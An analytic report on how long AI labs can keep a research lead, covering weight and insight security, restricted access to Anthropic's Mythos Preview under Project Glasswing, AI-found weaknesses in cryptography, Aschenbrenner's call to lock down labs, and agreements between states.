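If all five premises hold, the lab and its partners benefit from the research while others go without it for long enough. This conclusion is much less certain than any single premise. If each premise had an independent 80% chance of holding, the chance that all five hold would be only about one in three.

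The leading labs can probably protect their model weights from criminals but not from a capable state, since Faisal reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are at or just below RAND's security level 3. Insights are harder to protect, because a researcher can leave with them in memory and courts can do little about it. Labs can restrict access to a model, but once they sell it widely, others find ways to collect its answers and train their own models on them. The leading labs are three to ten months ahead of the best open models in public comparisons and probably further ahead internally, though their closest American rivals may be only weeks behind.

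### How a lab spends its lead

A lab has strong reasons not to use its lead for safety or defence. The agents that study how to control a model can also help build a stronger one, which earns more money and keeps the lab ahead of its rivals.

OpenAI's record gives some reason for doubt. In July 2023, the company made an unusually specific promise to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling superhuman AI, over four years. *Fortune* reported in May 2024, citing people familiar with the work, that the team doing this research had never received anything close to that share. OpenAI disbanded the team the same month. One broken promise doesn't show what every lab would do.

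Dividing the effort can defeat the purpose. In the earlier example, the lab could do 12 months' worth of safety research in four months. With only a quarter of its agents on the work, it would need 16 months, and by then the other agents would probably have built a much stronger model that needs its own safety research.

A lab that stops improving its models gradually loses its lead. The lab in the example was 12 months of outside research ahead, and its insights leaked after four months. If the leaks stop, it can spend 12 months working only on safety before outsiders catch up, but outsiders will have learned all its secrets after four months if the leaks continue. Leopold Aschenbrenner has suggested using a lead for an extra six months of alignment research, which would be possible only if the leaks stopped. Poor security therefore also makes safety work less likely, because a lab that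 expects to lose its lead soon has a strong reason to keep racing.

### Weeks, months and years

How long a lead must last depends on what the lab wants to do with it.

*Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that severe software flaws found by the company's Claude Mythos Preview model took two weeks to patch on average. By convention, whoever finds a flaw then waits about 45 days before publishing the details, so that users can install the patch. The details therefore have to stay secret for about two months.

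Doing safety research before the next model requires keeping the research secret for months, perhaps nine, while a lasting monopoly requires years of secrecy. The table shows how low the monthly risk of a leak must be to keep the total risk at 6%, and roughly which RAND security level each aim needs.

| Aim | Time needed | Highest acceptable risk per month | Attackers to plan for | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
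| Fix a flaw before others exploit it | 2 months | 3% | Criminals and lone insiders | 3 |
| Do safety research before building a stronger model | 9 months | 0.7% | States' routine operations | 4 |
| Keep a lasting monopoly | 5 years | 0.1% | States' top-priority operations | 5 |

RAND didn't match its security levels to aims in this way. This report matches them by how long the attackers RAND describes would work, which is about a year for a routine state operation and several years for a top-priority one. A state that starts from nothing will probably be too late to steal a secret that the lab needs to keep for only two months, but a state that already has a spy in the lab may be in time.

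Security doesn't stop a rival from making the same discovery independently, and the chance that one has done so grows over time. If a rival has a 2% chance of making the discovery each month, the lab has an 83% chance of still being the only one with it after nine months, but only a 30% chance after five years.

### Restricted access to Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in early April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to organisations that could use it to repair important software. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft, and Anthropic gave access to more than 40 others. The model had already found serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon. Anthropic was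 willing to share the model with Google, a rival developer of leading models, while withholding it from the public.

In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). They included suppliers of power, water and healthcare, and each had to meet security requirements first. But a lab may not always have sole control over who uses its models. The US government once issued an export control directive to suspend all access to two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

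Defenders gained a lot from the restricted access. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times the number it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Progress was slower in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and published these figures on 22 May.

| Stage | Severe flaws |
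|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as severe | 1,094 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

(The 530 include some unchecked flaws that maintainers had asked to receive directly.)

Only 14% of the reported flaws had a known patch. Anthropic had probably missed some patches, and it expected many more soon because most of the reports were recent. But several maintainers had too little time to keep up, and some asked the company to slow down. If a maintainer fixes flaws one at a time and each takes two weeks, ten reports take 20 weeks.

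Anthropic predicted in June that many other companies would have comparable models within six to twelve months. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which could also build complete attacks, came about three months later. The restriction therefore lasted long enough to fix many flaws, including Mozilla's, but probably not those in most of the world's important software.

The restriction on access to Mythos also failed in one case on the first day. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a handful of people in a private online forum had used the model regularly since its announcement. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reported that they had guessed its web address, and Fortune (2026) reported that one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. Anthropic found no evidence that they had affected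 its core systems. This may be the API key incident that Anthropic later described, since the dates roughly match.

Such failures become likely as a programme grows. If each organisation has a 2% chance of letting in an unauthorised person in a given month, the chance that at least one does is 64% with 50 organisations and 98% with 200. But a lab can cut off a few intruders once it finds them, so restricted access can still serve a purpose like Glasswing's after a small breach.

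### AI discoveries about encryption

Weaknesses in encryption are harder to deal with than ordinary software flaws. When the mathematics behind a method is weak, everyone who uses the method may have to replace it rather than patch it. Labs handled three such discoveries in different ways in 2026.

In July, Anthropic published an attack on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview cut the work needed to break the smallest test version by a factor of 67 million, from about 2^64 operations to 2^38. HAWK's designers withdrew the proposal. Publishing the attack was an easy decision because NIST, the US standards agency, was still evaluating HAWK.

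On 30 November, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, a family of methods designed to resist quantum computers. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that Anthropic had first shown the work to outside cryptographers and the US government. The cryptographers found that the attack needed far more computing power than existing attacks, which are already impractical, *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports. Publication therefore exposed little and let other researchers check the mathematics.

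Anthropic and OpenAI kept the third discovery secret. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. They had told the government, restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their strongest models. They would not publish their methods or say exactly when they had made the discoveries. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the labs had not broken the encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. One fear among US intelligence officials was that China could steal the work.

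The secret would have to last for years to protect everyone. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to move their own systems to newer encryption by the first half of 2027. A US executive order sets deadlines of 2030 and 2031 for the most important systems and gives federal agencies until 2035 to finish. The National Security Agency (NSA) warned that adversaries are also storing encrypted messages to read later. If a message sent with a vulnerable method in 2030 must stay private for ten years, attackers must remain unable to use the weakness until 2040. Keeping the secret that long would take something like level 5 security, which neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has, and would also require that no rival make the same discovery.

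### What a warning gives away

If a lab can't keep a secret until everyone has switched, it has good reason to warn people early. But rivals will also learn from the warning that there is something to find.

The companies had kept the details of their findings secret, but outsiders had learned the subject from hints before any official warning. In October, Birch pointed out that OpenAI's list of 376 mathematics papers contained no cryptography. The Information's *Why Anthropic’s Cryptography Findings Spooked Encryption Experts* described vague posts by employees and claims from researchers who said they had seen findings.

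On 2 December, the NSA and two other US bodies announced that AI companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use, but named no companies or algorithms. But the NSA told operators of sensitive government systems to remove several unapproved methods, including some that commonly secure websites, sign software and protect cryptocurrencies. It did not say that any of these methods was broken. It suggested larger versions of older methods, such as 3,072-bit RSA, as a temporary measure, and left the new lattice-based standards unchanged.

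Defenders then gave away more clues by acting on the warning. According to Paktechstan, Faisal's outlet, Google's Chrome browser will stop trusting website certificates that use P-256, a common encryption method, on 15 March 2027. This doesn't prove that P-256 is weak, since Google had already planned to replace older methods, but a rival deciding where to look first would notice the change.

Such clues shorten a rival's search, as OpenAI's announcement of o1 did. If a rival has 12 methods to examine, each taking a month, and one of them is weak, narrowing the list to three cuts the average search from six and a half months to two. The labs withhold the dates, which at least hides how strong a model the work requires.

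The warning was still probably justified. It might save a capable rival four and a half months, but it caused Anthropic and OpenAI to bring forward, or at least announce, a move they had planned for several years later. Since two labs had found the weaknesses separately, a third might have found them without the warning.

The government has also tried to slow further discoveries. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic paused AI research on cryptography at the NSA's request, according to *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post. The agency is considering security clearances for people doing sensitive work of this kind, a first look at important findings, and limits on what customers' models can do. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says the agency wanted the labs to confine any further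 research to a small team that coordinates with it.

Sam Altman of OpenAI defended the government's right to decide who sees AI cryptography research and when. Others doubt that the restrictions can succeed. *NSA AI cryptography curbs* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the objection that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math". The US government tried to control encryption in the 1990s and failed. Industry and independent experts also warned that controls would harm national security, according to *AI encryption research spurs government-industry clash over potential restrictions* (Geller, 2026).

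A short pause could still help, because it would limit what a thief can take while the labs improve their security. A pause of several years would help less, because foreign researchers could continue, as the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser has argued, and American defenders would be slower to learn which methods to replace.

### Aschenbrenner's call to lock down the labs

Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness makes the best-known case for much stricter secrecy. He most feared that China would steal the weights of an automated AI researcher and immediately use them to speed up its own research. But he wanted labs to protect their insights first, because labs were already developing the methods that later models would use.

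He thought a lab could use its research while denying it to others, because only dozens of people need the key details of a breakthrough and the lab can vet and monitor them closely. He compared the labs with quantitative trading firms, which keep their advantage even though an employee could give it away in an hour's conversation. The comparison is encouraging but incomplete, because trading firms mainly worry about competitors rather than foreign intelligence services, and many use non-compete agreements, which labs in California can't.

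To protect weights, Aschenbrenner proposed isolated data centres guarded like military bases, researchers with security clearances working in secure rooms, and constant test attacks by the NSA. He thought only the government could provide this. A security expert had estimated that even after a private crash programme to improve security, China could probably still steal the weights if it made the theft its top priority.

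He also answered the objection that security slows research. A lab that accepts a 10% slowdown may lose to its competitors, but the country is better off keeping 90% of its progress than letting a rival steal all of it. Under the earlier break-even rule, a 10% slowdown is worthwhile if it delays leaks from four months to about four and a half. Good security could easily achieve that, but moving every researcher into secure rooms would probably slow the work by more than 10%.

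Aschenbrenner's best historical example is a measurement that was kept secret. In 1940, the physicist Enrico Fermi found that graphite could work in a nuclear reactor, and Leo Szilard persuaded him not to publish. In Germany, Walther Bothe wrongly concluded that graphite was unsuitable, and the German project chose heavy water, which was scarce. Aschenbrenner thinks the secrecy was crucial because Fermi's result would have exposed the mistake. Some historians give Bothe's error less weight, because pure graphite was expensive and other German scientists suspected that impurities had caused the error. Still, the case shows that keeping one result secret can matter even when a rival knows the general idea.

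The proposal is least convincing on how the country would use its lead. A lead of one or two years would leave time for safety work, as he argues, but it wouldn't force the country to slow down. He also expects superintelligence to decide military competition, so a government that believed him would be tempted to use the time to get further ahead. Strict secrecy would make this harder for outsiders to discover and would give a few people a great deal of power.

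The length of the lead is also doubtful. He expected American labs to be years ahead by default if they could keep their secrets. The best Chinese open model is now about three months behind the best publicly released American models. Either the secrets leaked, as he feared, or he overestimated how large a lead they would provide.

### Agreements between states

Other people conclude from the same leaks that no country can keep a long lead, and that states should agree on limits instead. A group of scientists in Chicago made a similar argument about the atomic bomb in the Franck Report of June 1945. They told the US government that secrecy could not prevent an arms race and that the weapons needed international control. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that a race to build superintelligence would defeat its own purpose, and that the United States and China have good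 reasons to cooperate.

If leads are short, the leading country and its rival both give up little by agreeing to limits, because the leader would soon lose its advantage anyway and the rival no longer has to fear being years behind.

Each side of an agreement has to know whether the other is complying. The American plan for international control of atomic energy failed in 1946, partly because the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about whether inspections or disarmament should come first. AI would be harder to inspect in some ways. Inspectors can count chips in large data centres, but they can't see what a researcher knows. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 90,000 chips to train today would take 10,000 in two years, and a smaller site is easier to hide.

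Leaks make this problem worse because they could also give a hidden project the newest methods, making an agreement easier to break. So even people who favour an agreement because secrets leak easily still need labs to protect their insights.

### Releasing defensive tools widely

Supporters of wide release object that restricting a model also keeps it from people who need it for defence. Anthropic accepts much of this argument. In June, when Glasswing had about 200 members, the company wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools.

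Some tools are already safe enough to offer more widely. Anthropic sells businesses Claude Security, which uses its public models to find and repair software flaws. In the product's first three weeks, one of those models helped patch more than 2,100 flaws. That total isn't directly comparable with the 75 patches for severe open-source flaws, but Anthropic thinks the work went faster largely because companies were repairing their own code.

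Attackers may use the same tools faster than defenders can. Suppose an attacker needs a week to find and exploit a flaw, while the software's maker needs two weeks to write a patch and users need another 45 days to install it. If everyone gets the tool on the same day, users are exposed for about 52 days. Giving the maker a two-month head start would prevent this. Delaying wider release much longer would not help those users, and it would leave the makers of other software without the tool.

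Restricting access for a short period and then releasing widely would often be better than doing only one of these, provided the lab develops safeguards against misuse before the wide release. In June, Anthropic said that it did not have safeguards strong enough for models like Mythos Preview, and that it knew of no other developer that did.

Defences are easier to share for encryption, because people can use the new standards without learning how to attack the old methods. Anthropic and OpenAI can therefore help a bank defend itself while keeping their findings and methods secret.
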